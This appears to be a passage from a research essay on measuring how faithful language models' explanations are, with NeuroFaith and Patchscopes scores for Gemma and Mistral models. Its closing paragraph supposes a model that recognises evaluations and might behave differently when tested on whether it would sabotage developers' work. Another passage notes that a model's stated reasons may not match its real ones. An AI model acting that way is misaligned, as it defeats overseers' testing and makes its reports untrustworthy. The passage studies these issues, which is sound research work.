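One of their tasks requires two steps. To name the country of the person who directed the film *Persona*, a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then recall that he was Swedish. The explanation includes the director's name, and the researchers look for that name in the activations where earlier work suggests it should be. They read those activations with Patchscopes, a method that uses a language model to describe a hidden state in words. They count the explanation as faithful if the name appears in at least one description.

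| Model | Questions answered correctly | Faithful explanations of correct answers | Faithful explanations of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.1% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.6% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 22.3% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.2% | 51.1% | 32.6% |

An explanation of a wrong answer can be faithful, because the model may have represented the wrong director. The scores depend on Patchscopes, which could miss a name that is present or produce one that is not. On this task, the method tests whether the name is present but not whether the model uses it. Bhan and colleagues have a second version of the score that tests for use, based on estimates of how much each concept influences the answer.

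An explanation can meet either standard without meeting the other. Suppose a model has memorised the link between *Persona* and Sweden and never represents Bergman, but explains its answer by naming him. NeuroFaith would count the explanation as unfaithful. An observer who hadn't known who directed the film could still use the explanation to correctly predict that the model would give the same answer for another Bergman film. If the model does identify Bergman first, its explanation would be faithful, but an observer who already knew who directed the film would learn nothing from it, so the simulatability gain would be zero.

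A wrong prediction does not prove that the explanation of the original answer was false either. Bhan and colleagues point out that a model may base its answer on a different part of the input after an edit. The assistant might really have kept the lorry off the bridge because of the weight limit, then kept the car off to save the driver the toll.

Prediction tests are least informative about states that do not affect the behaviour being tested. For example, a model might recognise that a set of chemistry questions is an evaluation but answer them exactly as it would for a student. Knowing this would not improve predictions of its answers to those questions, or to edited versions that it answered in the same way. It could still matter a great deal to developers, because the model might behave differently if it also recognised a test of whether it would sabotage their work.
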